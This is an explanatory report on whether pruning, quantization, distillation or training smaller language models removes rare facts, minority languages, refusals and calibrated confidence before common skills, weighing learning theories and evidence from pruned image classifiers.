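# Are Rarely Used Behaviours the First Thing a Smaller or Compressed AI Model Loses?

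## How a model's capacity is reduced and how losses are compared

A neural network takes in text or an image as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them in a series of layers, and outputs a prediction. The fixed numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which are set during training. The intermediate results are its activations, which differ for every input. A chat model gets its weights in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) over an enormous body of text. In post-training, its developers use a much smaller set of examples and ratings to make it follow instructions and decline some requests.

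The number of weights and the precision of each one set a network's capacity, meaning how much it can store and compute. More capacity takes more memory and electricity, so engineers look for ways to manage with less. They often succeed, and a model cut to about a quarter of its size may score within a point or two of the original on the usual tests. But those tests may miss losses in whatever the model seldom uses, such as its knowledge of obscure facts and small languages, or its ability to refuse dangerous requests and say "I don't know" when it should.

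The suspicion matters because people often run a copy of a model that nobody tested. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that anyone running a chat model on a laptop or phone is probably using a 4-bit copy, while the developer evaluated the full-precision original. Kaya adds that people check a copy's capability but assume its refusals are intact. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models with public weights. Among the popular models it annotated, quantized ones (those with low-precision weights) rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the community had published hundreds of compressed copies of a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B,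 and that their quality varied widely. This report calls each such copy, made by one method at one setting, a build.

Users of hosted models may not know which version they are getting. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three statistical tests for detecting when a provider has swapped in a quantized copy, and none could reliably detect the 8-bit copies of two of the three models tested.

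A model can score almost as well at 4-bit precision as at 16-bit. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a model with nine billion parameters (roughly, weights) solved 80.0% of a set of data-handling tasks at 4 bits and 81.3% at 16 bits. This result doesn't show whether 4-bit storage damages skills outside the task set, and most rare behaviours fall outside any task set. Some models are also released at low precision rather than compressed afterwards. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights from the start of fine-tuning, according to NVIDIA's page on the model.

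### Four ways to end up with less capacity

Pruning removes parts of a trained network: single weights, neurons, whole layers, or the specialised sub-networks called experts that some models contain. The share removed is the sparsity. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its weight matrix has the rows (0.9, −0.1) and (0.2, −0.7). Magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity changes these rows to (0.9, 0) and (0, −0.7). For the input (1, 1), the outputs change from 0.8 and −0.5 to 0.9 and −0.7, which are similar to the original values. For the input (0, 1), the first output changes from −0.1 to 0. Anything that relied on that small weight is lost, even though the layer as a whole still seems to work. This is why people suspect that compression removes rare behaviours first, although the example doesn't show that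 rare behaviours depend on small weights.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Four bits can represent sixteen values. Take the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.04 and 0.18. A common scheme divides them by a shared scale, here 0.1, chosen so that the largest becomes 7, the top of the range of whole numbers from −8 to 7. Rounding gives 7, −3, 0 and 2. When the model runs, the software multiplies these by the scale and gets 0.70, −0.30, 0 and 0.20. The smallest weight has become zero, as it would under pruning. Had the first weight been 2.10, the scale would have been 0.3, and 0.18 would have come back as 0.30. One large weight makes rounding less precise for every weight that shares its scale, so practical builds give each small group of weights its own scale. In the default builds that Kaya tested, a group holds 64 weights, and storing the extra numbers for each group means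 that a "4-bit" build uses 4.5 bits per weight.

Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, put the size of a seven-billion-parameter model at about 13 GB with 16-bit weights, 7 GB with 8-bit and 4 GB with 4-bit, a large enough reduction to run it on a phone instead of a workstation. Most reduced-precision models are made by rounding the weights of a finished model. Developers with more computing power can instead simulate the rounding during training, so that the weights adapt to it.

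Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. In some versions, the student learns to reproduce the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next words. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give 85% to "Canberra" and 10% to "Sydney", whereas ordinary text shows only the word that came next. In other versions, the student trains only on text the teacher writes. Either way, the student gets evidence of the teacher's behaviour only on the inputs the teacher was given.

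The remaining option is to train a model with fewer parameters from random starting weights. Researchers who do this at several sizes, a practice known as small-model scaling, can see which skills appear only above a certain size.

Pruning and quantization start from weights that already encode a behaviour, and distillation starts from a teacher that displays it, but a small model trained from scratch has neither. If a pruned model can no longer name the river through a provincial town, and the original could, it has lost a fact, whereas a small model trained from scratch may never have learned it. A behaviour might take many more weights to learn than to keep, so evidence about what small models fail to learn is only indirect evidence about what compression destroys.

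Distillation falls between the two, because the student need not inherit any of the teacher's weights. The measured loss therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a pruned or quantized model with its own uncompressed version, but a distilled student with the same student before distillation. A student can improve on that baseline and still be unable to do much of what its teacher does. Developers also combine the methods. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a student that begins as a quantized copy and then undergoes a short distillation, which took about two hours on a large cluster.

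### What calibration data does

Magnitude pruning and plain rounding use only the weights. Many current methods also use calibration data, a sample of text run through the model to record its activations. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2024) reports that the sample is usually 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, drawn at random from web text. That is about 262,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of a modern model's pre-training data.

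The small matrix from before shows how the calibration sample can affect which weights are removed. Wanda, a widely used pruning method, scores each weight by its absolute value times the typical size of the input it multiplies, and removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row. Suppose that in the sample the first input is typically 0.1 and the second is typically 1. The weights in the row (0.9, −0.1) then score 0.09 and 0.10, so Wanda removes the 0.9. Now suppose that the first input is small only because it responds to Welsh and the sample is all in English. Wanda still removes the weight, even if the model's Welsh depends heavily on it. The example is invented, but it shows the most direct way compression could single out a rare behaviour. If the calibration data doesn't include the behaviour, the scores don't reflect which weights it needs.

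The strength of this effect depends on the compression method. Williams and colleagues compressed Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 67.8% on their tasks before compression, using either web text or random tokens as the sample. With AWQ, a 4-bit quantization method, the model averaged 66.9% with web text and 66.0% with random tokens. With SparseGPT, a pruning method that removed half the weights, the averages were 54.8% and 47.3%. The sample therefore mattered far more for pruning than for quantization, at least for average accuracy on English tasks.

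*UniComp* (2026) replaced the default sample with mathematics and reasoning questions. Pruned models then reasoned substantially better. Quantized models reasoned about as well as before, but one of them fell from 79.55 to 54.57 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Quantization can evidently be sensitive to the sample too, and the damage can appear in a skill other than the one the sample was meant to protect.

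### Three meanings of "rarely used"

People confuse three different properties of a behaviour. It may have a low training frequency, meaning that the training data contains few examples of it. It may be rarely triggered after release because users seldom call on it. Or it may be weakly stored, meaning that the model produces it but scores that output only slightly above the next best, so a small disturbance is enough to change it.

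An ordinary chat model's weights do not change as people use it, so a skill does not fade for lack of practice. How often people use a behaviour after release can matter indirectly, because it may influence what goes into the calibration data and it influences how soon anyone notices that the behaviour has gone. How often a fact appeared in training cannot directly affect compression either, since a program that rounds weights has no record of that frequency. If frequency affects what is lost, it must do so through the way training stored the behaviour or through the calibration sample.

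Several theories of learning predict, with good reason, that a model stores rare material more weakly. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys work on the long tail, the many items that each occur rarely but together make up much of the data. It notes that the expected training signal for a fact is proportional to its frequency, and that updates from more common material can overwrite it. But the link is loose, since even a choice that comes up constantly, such as "big" or "large", is often decided by a tiny margin. A model may also retain a distinctive sentence after only a few repetitions. *ReQAT* (2026), a study of 4-bit reasoning models, finds that the model's first choice changes at tokens where it was already uncertain. These tokens are turning points in the reasoning and are not necessarily rare.

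The behaviours that people worry about most do not line up neatly on the three scales.

| Behaviour | Frequency in training | Frequency in use | Strength of storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | Few mentions each, by definition | Any one fact seldom comes up; obscure questions as a group come up often | Often thin margins, with exceptions |
| Minority languages | A small share of the text | Seldom for most users, all day for speakers | Usually weaker, varying by language and task |
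| Refusals | Scarce in pre-training, plentiful in post-training | Seldom for ordinary users, constantly for an attacker | Likely strong on blatant requests, thin on borderline ones |
| Calibrated confidence | No natural count for numerical confidence; written admissions of ignorance are scarce | Numerical confidence comes with every answer; admissions only when knowledge runs out | A pattern across many answers, with no single margin |

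Refusal is the clearest example of why this distinction matters. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that models fresh from pre-training refused 10–31% of harmful requests, while models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training, refused 37–75%. Refusal is therefore largely learned late, so it is rare as a share of all training but not rare in the stage that produced it. If a compressed model refused less often, that would be little evidence about the effect of training frequency in general.

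Calibrated confidence, meaning confidence that matches how often the model is right, is even harder to classify. *ReQAT* reports that quantization lowers the probability of the most likely token and raises the probabilities of competing tokens. A model's stated or computed confidence can therefore change even when all its answers stay the same.

### Which loss comes first depends on the measure

Suppose a model answers 80% of common questions and 20% of rare ones correctly before compression, and 72% and 14% afterwards. Accuracy fell more on the common questions in percentage points (8 versus 6), but more on the rare ones as a share of the original accuracy (30% versus 10%).

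| Measure | Common questions | Rare questions | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point loss | 8 points | 6 points | Common |
| Relative loss | 10% | 30% | Rare |
| Growth in errors | 40% | 7.5% | Common |
| Odds after ÷ odds before | 0.64 | 0.65 | Nearly equal |

Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so they fall from 4 to about 2.57 for the common questions and from 0.25 to about 0.16 for the rare ones. All three measures are correct, but they support different conclusions, so an author who reports only one has partly chosen the conclusion. Percentage points count the additional failures per hundred questions, which is what a user experiences. Relative loss is the share of the model's former competence that has gone, and it favours the claim that rare knowledge is fragile. The odds fall by about the same proportion for both groups, which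 suggests that a disturbance affecting every question equally would produce nearly this whole pattern, even if rare knowledge were not especially fragile.

Floor effects also distort these comparisons. A score cannot fall much below what guessing would produce, which is 25% on a test with four options. If accuracy drops from 30% to 27% on rare questions and from 80% to 72% on common ones, the rare group loses only 3 points, and both groups lose 10% of their original score. Measured above chance, however, the rare group falls from 5 points to 2, a loss of 60%, while the common group falls from 55 points to 47, a loss of about 15%. A model that scored near chance on rare items before it was compressed can therefore look robust on them because its score had little room to fall.

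Some experimenters avoid floor effects by keeping only the questions that the original model answered correctly. This introduces a bias, because answers in that set can only change from right to wrong. Accuracy on rare items that the model got right by luck or by a narrow margin would therefore fall steeply under any disturbance, including random noise.

Average accuracy can also hide many changes in individual answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) ran six quantization schemes on seven standard tests. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original throughout, yet with five of the six schemes a sizeable share of answers, up to 13.6%, changed between right and wrong. They called these changes flips. Researchers studying retrained models had long used a broader measure, churn, which is the share of individual answers that change, whether or not the average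 does. Flips exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the paper's multiple-choice figures by roughly another 20–40%.

Compression can turn many wrong answers into right ones because models tend to choose wrong answers by smaller margins. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Llama-2-70B's top option led by an average of 0.758 in probability when it was correct and 0.434 when it was wrong. One form of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones. Somewhat more than a third of changed wrong answers tend to become correct, and gains and losses were nearly even. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found a similar symmetry in single tokens, where compression reduced small leads about as often as it increased them.

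Nikolić and colleagues express the change in score as *v*(2*f* − 1)/*N*, where *v* of the *N* answers flip between right and wrong and a fraction *f* of those flips are improvements. With 100 flips in 1,000 questions, an even split leaves the score unchanged, while 40 improvements and 60 losses lower it by two percentage points. Many answers in a group of weakly stored rare items could therefore flip without changing the group's average, though that doesn't help someone who relied on one of the lost answers.

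Not every changed answer is a sign of damage. Kaya measured changes in 8-bit copies because their predictions on reference text are almost identical to the original's. Between 3.0% and 10.1% of the replies to harmful requests still switched between complying and not complying, with no detectable shift in the overall compliance rate. Any claim that compression has eroded a behaviour needs to show a change larger than this kind of baseline.

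Finally, a comparison of common and rare behaviours has to test both on the same compressed model. Cheng and colleagues applied the same two settings to twelve models, removing 30% of the weights in one and rounding them to 4 bits in the other. The order in which mathematics, code and question answering suffered changed from model to model, and the size of the losses varied by two orders of magnitude. This makes it hard to rank the loss of rare facts in a pruned model against the loss of a minority language in a different, quantized model. Comparisons between methods are fairer at equal memory. In the data-handling tests mentioned earlier, the nine-billion-parameter model at 4 bits beat a four-billion-parameter model at 16 bits while taking up less space.

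An experimenter also has to increase the compression in steps to see which behaviours decline first, because a single compressed model cannot show the order. The range of compression in which an order is visible may be narrow. In the Pythia models, a family built for research, Cheng and colleagues found that simple rounding caused small losses at 4 bits and above and large ones at 3, and Felicio found that by 2 bits 94–100% of next-token choices had changed, common and rare alike.

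## Why theories of learning expect rare behaviours to go first

Five lines of theory address how a network stores things that are rare in its training data. Most were developed to explain why large networks learn as well as they do, so they apply more directly to training a small model than to shrinking a finished one. Four deal with how often something occurs in the training data, and the fifth deals with how firmly the model has stored it. None deals with how often people use a behaviour after the model is released.

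### Memorizing the long tail

Image classifiers usually fit their training data almost perfectly, including the examples with wrong labels. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that memorizing is often the best available strategy, although textbooks treat such a close fit as a fault because a model that memorizes noise should do worse on new data.

In this argument, each class of data is a mixture of many subpopulations. Images of birds, for example, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. The learner starts without information about how common each subpopulation is, and it cannot label one reliably without at least one training example from it. If the frequencies have a long tail, many subpopulations will appear in the training data only once. Some of these single examples are outliers that will hardly ever recur. Others come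 from subpopulations with a frequency of about 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, and new data will probably contain more of them. The learner cannot distinguish the two kinds from one example, so it has to memorize both to benefit from the useful kind.

Feldman turns this into a lower bound:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

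where τ₁ = E[*f*²(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[*f*(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹], and *f* is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to *f*(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is simply the average frequency of the subpopulations that appeared once. Similar terms cover those that appeared twice, three times and so on. Getting one of these wrong costs more, because a subpopulation that appeared more often is probably more common. A learner that can memorize only so much should therefore give up the singletons first.

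Feldman calculates τ₁ for 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law (the frequency of the *i*-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/*i*). It comes to about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. Getting all of them wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, to the error. With ten classes, guessing would get a tenth of them right, so the increase would be about 7 points, on top of an unavoidable 15. This added error comes from moderately rare subpopulations. If no subpopulation had a frequency near 1/*n*, and every singleton came from a far rarer one, ignoring the singletons would add almost no error.

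The added error also differs between groups of data. Feldman measures memorization of an example as the chance that the model labels it correctly after training on it, minus the chance when the training data leaves it out. If this quantity were capped at 0.5, a group with 5,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples would have a lowest achievable error of 1.8% without the cap, and the cap would add 1.5 percentage points. For a group with as many subpopulations but only 10,000 examples, the lowest error would be 11.3% and the cap would add 3.5 points. The smaller group's error rises by more than twice as many points, but that is a 31% increase, compared with 83% for the larger group. Here too, which group looks worse off depends on whether the increase is measured in points or relative to the original error.

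Feldman lists model compression among the techniques that limit memorization, but the theorem is about a learner that did not fit the singletons during training. It does not establish whether rounding or pruning a trained network removes its memorized examples before anything else.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. To measure what each training image contributes, they trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the models that had seen the image with those that had not. Retraining without each image in turn would have taken millions of training runs. They then looked for pairs of a memorized training image (one with a memorization score of at least 0.25) and a test image of the same class that depended on it, meaning that seeing the training image raised the chance of labelling the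 test image correctly by at least 0.15.

They found 35 such pairs in MNIST (handwritten digits), 1,015 in CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 1,641 in the much larger ImageNet. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended on just one training image. When they retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the test images in these pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop, so the memorized images had helped almost only with test images similar to them, as the theory predicts. Some of the effect comes from how people assembled the datasets, since the strongest pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or images from the same series, but more than 80% of the pairs were weaker than that.

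Feldman and Zhang conclude that techniques that limit memorization will disproportionately harm under-represented subpopulations, and that reducing a model's size is likely to have this effect. They did not shrink any models, so this is a prediction. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that language results support the theory, but it doubts that some of the settings in which theorists have proved memorization necessary resemble typical datasets.

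### Learning skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small procedure such as continuing a numbered list. ("Quantization" here does not refer to low-precision weights.) They assume that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that how often quanta help predict the training text follows a power law. The *k*-th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to *k*^−(α+1), for some positive α.

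A network that has learned the first *K* quanta still makes avoidable errors wherever it needs a later one. The frequencies of the later quanta add up to a total proportional to *K*^−α, and the network's avoidable loss (the part of its prediction error that more learning could remove) shrinks at that rate. If every quantum takes up *C* parameters, a network with *N* parameters has room for about *N*/*C* of them. Its avoidable loss is then proportional to *N*^−α, the kind of smooth curve researchers observe when they train models of increasing size.

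The team measured an exponent of 0.083 in the first six Pythia models they tested. On this theory, halving a model's parameters would remove the rarer half of its quanta, but the avoidable loss would rise by a factor of only 2^0.083, or about 6%. This theory explains more directly than any of the others how a smaller model could score almost as well and still lack much of what it seldom needs.

The team checked the mechanism on an artificial task of 500 puzzles, some of which came up far more often than others. To solve a puzzle, a network had to work out whether the number of 1s among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Larger networks solved more puzzles, roughly from most to least frequent, and each puzzle had a rough minimum network size needed to solve it. The order was noisier when the team varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, possibly because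 the random starting weights influenced which puzzles a network learned.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped a small model's predictions by the skills they seemed to involve, and found that group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory implied −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Most individual predictions improved gradually over several model sizes rather than at a single one. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training.

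Two of the simplifications matter for rare behaviours. First, quanta surely differ in size, so a network might have room for a rare fact but not for a common, complicated skill. Other work ranks skills by frequency multiplied by contribution to the loss, or by the strength of the training signal relative to noise. Second, data can also be the limit, because a network needs enough examples of a quantum to learn it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the limits of network size and data in one formula and notes that repeated passes over the same text do not create new rare skills. A small model may therefore lack a skill because its training data did not contain it.

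The theory predicts the order in which a model learns skills. Compression would remove them in the reverse order only if it removed the weights behind rare skills first. A method whose calibration data mostly involves common skills might come close to this, but plain rounding is applied without regard to how rare a skill is.

### How many facts fit in a weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information language models can store by training them only on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, all chosen at random except the place of work, which followed from the employer. The random facts could not be inferred from one another, and the number of bits needed to record them was known exactly. Each person's attributes came to 47.6 bits, not counting the name. They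 then measured how well a model predicted the words that carried these facts, ignoring the rest of the sentence, and used the result to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored.

Models with between one million and half a billion parameters stored at most about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. Depth and width made little difference. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per parameter in well-trained models.

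| Exposures per fact | Precision of weights | Bits per parameter | People the model can store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16-bit | 2 | 4.2 million |
| 1,000 | 8-bit | 2 | 4.2 million |
| 1,000 | 4-bit | 0.7 | 1.5 million |
| 100 | 16-bit | 1 | 2.1 million |

By this estimate, the 8-bit version makes the best use of memory. A 4-bit model with 200 million parameters would take the same space as an 8-bit model with 100 million, but it would hold 140 million bits of knowledge instead of 200 million. The 4-bit result comes from one software package, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need to be trained with the rounding applied. The figure of 2 bits per parameter is also uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits, from work that separated memorization from generalization, and treats 2–4 bits as the plausible range.

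These limits apply to the total a model can store, and a model well below its limit may have room to spare. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that seven billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. The main experiments also cannot show which facts are lost first, because every person appeared equally often within each run.

A further set of experiments mixed facts of different frequencies, and the results fit poorly with the idea that common material crowds out rare material. The facts of interest still appeared 100 times each, but seven-eighths of the training text consisted of other biographies. The model stored as many of the facts of interest as before when the extra text repeatedly described only 1,000 people, but its capacity for them fell by a factor of 20 when the extra text described 100 million people, each too seldom for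 the model to learn anything about them. Badhe and colleagues attribute the weakness of rare facts to dominant data overwriting them, but in this experiment the damage came from many even rarer facts. Marking the biographies containing the facts of interest with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

Allen-Zhu and Li also mention that when they removed the last layer of a model filled nearly to capacity, the share of knowledge lost could be far larger than that layer's share of the network. If facts depend on many layers, pruning whole layers may destroy common and rare facts together.

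### Rarely active features are cheap to store

So far, each fact or skill has taken up its own share of the network. Real networks seem to store things in overlapping patterns, an arrangement known as superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied it in a very small network that squeezes a list of features, **x**, into a shorter list of numbers, **h**, and then tries to rebuild the original:

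**h** = *W***x**, output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + *b*)

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, *W* is a matrix of weights, *b* is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network had five features but room for only two numbers. When the features were often active, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three, but when they were seldom active, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap.

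A simple calculation shows why. Suppose five features have evenly spaced directions around a circle, 72° apart, and one of them is active at strength 1. Its own output is 1, its two neighbours' outputs are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. Adding an offset of −0.31 and applying a ReLU sets the four inactive features to zero and leaves 0.69 for the active one. If two features that are not neighbours are active instead, each gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is below zero, so both disappear, and the inactive feature between them gets 0.31. When each feature is active in one input out of ten, an active feature has at least one non-neighbour active alongside it 19% of the time. When each is active in one input out of a thousand, this happens 0.2% of the time.

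Rare features therefore take less capacity to store, which counts against the simple hypothesis that rare behaviours are lost first. A network short of capacity can store extra rare features where it would have to drop extra common ones.

A rare feature can be easy to store and still be left out, because including it does less to reduce the training loss. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained small networks of this kind on 1,000 features of unequal frequency, and the more frequent features tended to be better represented. Most features had a strength close to either 1 or 0, meaning the networks represented them almost fully or hardly at all. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives every feature equal importance, describes a middle state in which directions overlap and the network still leaves out some features. Badhe and colleagues cite theoretical work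 in which low-frequency features have the most overlap and so suffer most from interference.

Compressing the five-feature network gives a more haphazard result. Suppose pruning deletes one of the network's two stored numbers and leaves only the horizontal position. The feature that pointed along the horizontal axis still works perfectly, but its two neighbours vanish and the remaining two become indistinguishable. Whether a feature survives depends on its direction, regardless of how often it occurs. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to real networks, but they are much less sure that the geometry will.

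### Margins and disturbed weights

The margin account starts from compression. Rounding or removing a weight disturbs it, and the model's answer changes when the combined disturbance is larger than the margin and acts against the preferred answer. Suppose a model chooses between two answers by comparing two scores, each of which is the sum of 100 activations multiplied by 100 weights. If **e**₁ and **e**₂ are the rounding errors in the two sets of weights and **h** is the list of activations, the answer changes when

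(**e**₁ − **e**₂) · **h** < −margin

With a largest weight of 0.70, the earlier rounding scheme spaces permitted values 0.10 apart at 4 bits and 0.23 apart at 3 bits. If every activation is 0.5 and the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly across a step, the resulting error in the margin has a standard deviation of 0.20 at 4 bits and 0.48 at 3 bits.

| Precision | Chance of a changed answer, margin 0.1 | Chance of a changed answer, margin 0.5 |
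|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 31% | 0.7% |
| 3-bit | 42% | 15% |

At 4 bits, answers with the thin margin are over 40 times as likely to change as those with the wide one, but at 3 bits they are less than three times as likely. This may be one reason behaviours disappear in a visible order only over a narrow range of compression. The account also fits Dutta and colleagues' finding that compression changes wrong answers, which have smaller margins, more often than right ones.

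Frequency does not appear in this calculation. It can still matter indirectly by widening the margin, but this effect may shrink with repetition. Under the usual training loss, with two possible answers, each example pushes the margin *m* up in proportion to 1/(1 + *e*^*m*), which is 0.5 when the margin is zero, 0.12 when it is 2 and less than 0.01 when it is 5. The thousandth repetition of a common fact therefore adds very little, and a rare behaviour that developers train intensively can end up with a margin about as wide as that of a common one. Refusals might be an example, since post-training concentrates on them.

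Feldman analyses an idealized classifier in which this has happened completely. Every training example, including the singletons, gets at least half of the largest achievable margin. Language models are probably far from that state for facts that appear only a handful of times in training, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models had not finished learning their facts after 100 exposures.

The disturbance may also be larger for behaviours missing from the calibration data, as in the earlier Welsh example, and then even a wide margin might not be enough to preserve them.

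### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Training a smaller model | Compressing a trained model | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail | Extra errors fall mainly on subpopulations with one or a few training examples | The same, if compression undoes memorization | Typical examples suffer as much as memorized ones |
| Quanta | The model learns the same skills in the same order but stops sooner | No firm prediction; rarest first if compression reverses the order of learning | Small models master rare skills and lack common ones of similar difficulty |
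| Storage limits | The total number of facts falls in proportion to size once the model is full | No loss while there is room to spare, then a loss of unspecified facts | Nearly full models keep all their facts at 4 bits, or lose many at 8 |
| Superposition | Rarely active features can share space, though the least useful still drop out | Damage depends on direction and overlap | Features with heavy overlap survive as well as those with little |
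| Margins | No direct prediction | The thinnest margins fail first, whatever their frequency | Rare answers change more often than common ones with equal margins and equal disturbance |

An experimenter could test the margin account against the others by matching rare and common facts on their margins before compression. If compression then changed both groups equally often, training frequency would matter only because it tends to leave rare facts with smaller margins. If the rare facts still did worse, repeating the test with calibration data that includes them could show whether the compression method had disturbed their weights more.

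## Pruned image classifiers and the examples they get wrong

Feldman and Zhang predicted that shrinking a network would harm rare cases most. Much of the direct evidence on this comes from image classifiers, which need little enough compute that researchers can train and prune them dozens of times. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) began this line of research by looking for the individual images that pruned and unpruned networks label differently.

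### Where pruned and unpruned networks disagree

The researchers used CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and CelebA (celebrity portraits, which the networks had to classify as blond or not blond). For each dataset, they trained 30 unpruned networks and 30 more at each level of sparsity. They pruned the networks gradually during training so the remaining weights could adapt.

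Any two networks disagree on some images by chance, so the team compared groups. An image counted as a disagreement if the most common label among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common label among the 30 unpruned ones. Neither label had to be correct. The ImageNet results, with two quantized versions for comparison, were:

| Version | Accuracy | Disagreements (of 50,000 images) | Classes significantly affected |
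|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 76.46% | 2,093 | 119 |

At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by about four points, while the majority label changed on a tenth of the images. Rounding from 32 bits to 16 (the 16-bit row) barely changes a network, yet it came with more disagreements than removing 30% of the weights. Most of the disagreements at low sparsity are therefore probably ordinary variation between sets of training runs.

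The last column counts classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. About 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass the 5% significance threshold by chance. The counts of 58 and 68 are barely above that, but 372 and 637 are far above it. The classes that did worse also lost more, on average, than the others gained, so heavy pruning concentrates its damage in some classes. But this doesn't show that the damage falls on rare classes, since ImageNet's classes are roughly the same size.

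### What people saw in the images

To find out what the disagreements had in common, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 ImageNet images without telling them which ones the pruned and unpruned models had classified differently. About 44% of the disagreement images required a fine distinction, such as rock crab versus fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Of the disagreement images, 59% contained several objects and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 40% and 9% of the others. Abstract depictions, such as paintings and sculptures, made up 6% of the disagreement images and 3% of the others.

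These images were also hard for the unpruned networks, which correctly labelled only 40% of the disagreement images at 90% sparsity, compared with 77% of all test images. So in most cases, pruning did not turn a correct label into a wrong one. Suppose a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, and the unpruned networks vote 17 to 13 for "canoe" over "paddle". If pruning switches three votes from "canoe" to "paddle", the majority label becomes "paddle". The margin account predicts this for any image with a close vote, however many similar images the training data contains.

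Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression impairs predictions on less frequent examples. But the volunteers mostly judged ambiguity and image quality, and the ImageNet experiment did not count how many similar images the networks had trained on. Tests on distorted photographs, which were absent from training, support the conclusion somewhat better. Removing 90% of the weights reduced accuracy from 42% to 25% on images with one kind of speckled noise, a much larger loss than on clean images. On images with altered brightness, accuracy fell only from 69% to 64%.

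### Blond men in CelebA

CelebA comes with labels for sex and age, which makes it possible to compare groups of different sizes. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, removed 95% of the weights from the blond-or-not classifier. Overall accuracy fell by a little over one point, but the errors grew unevenly:

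| Error | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond, labelled blond | 0.93% → 1.39% (up 50%) | 4.12% → 4.39% (up 6%) |
| Blond, labelled not blond | 62.65% → 67.92% (up 8%) | 19.09% → 26.78% (up 40%) |

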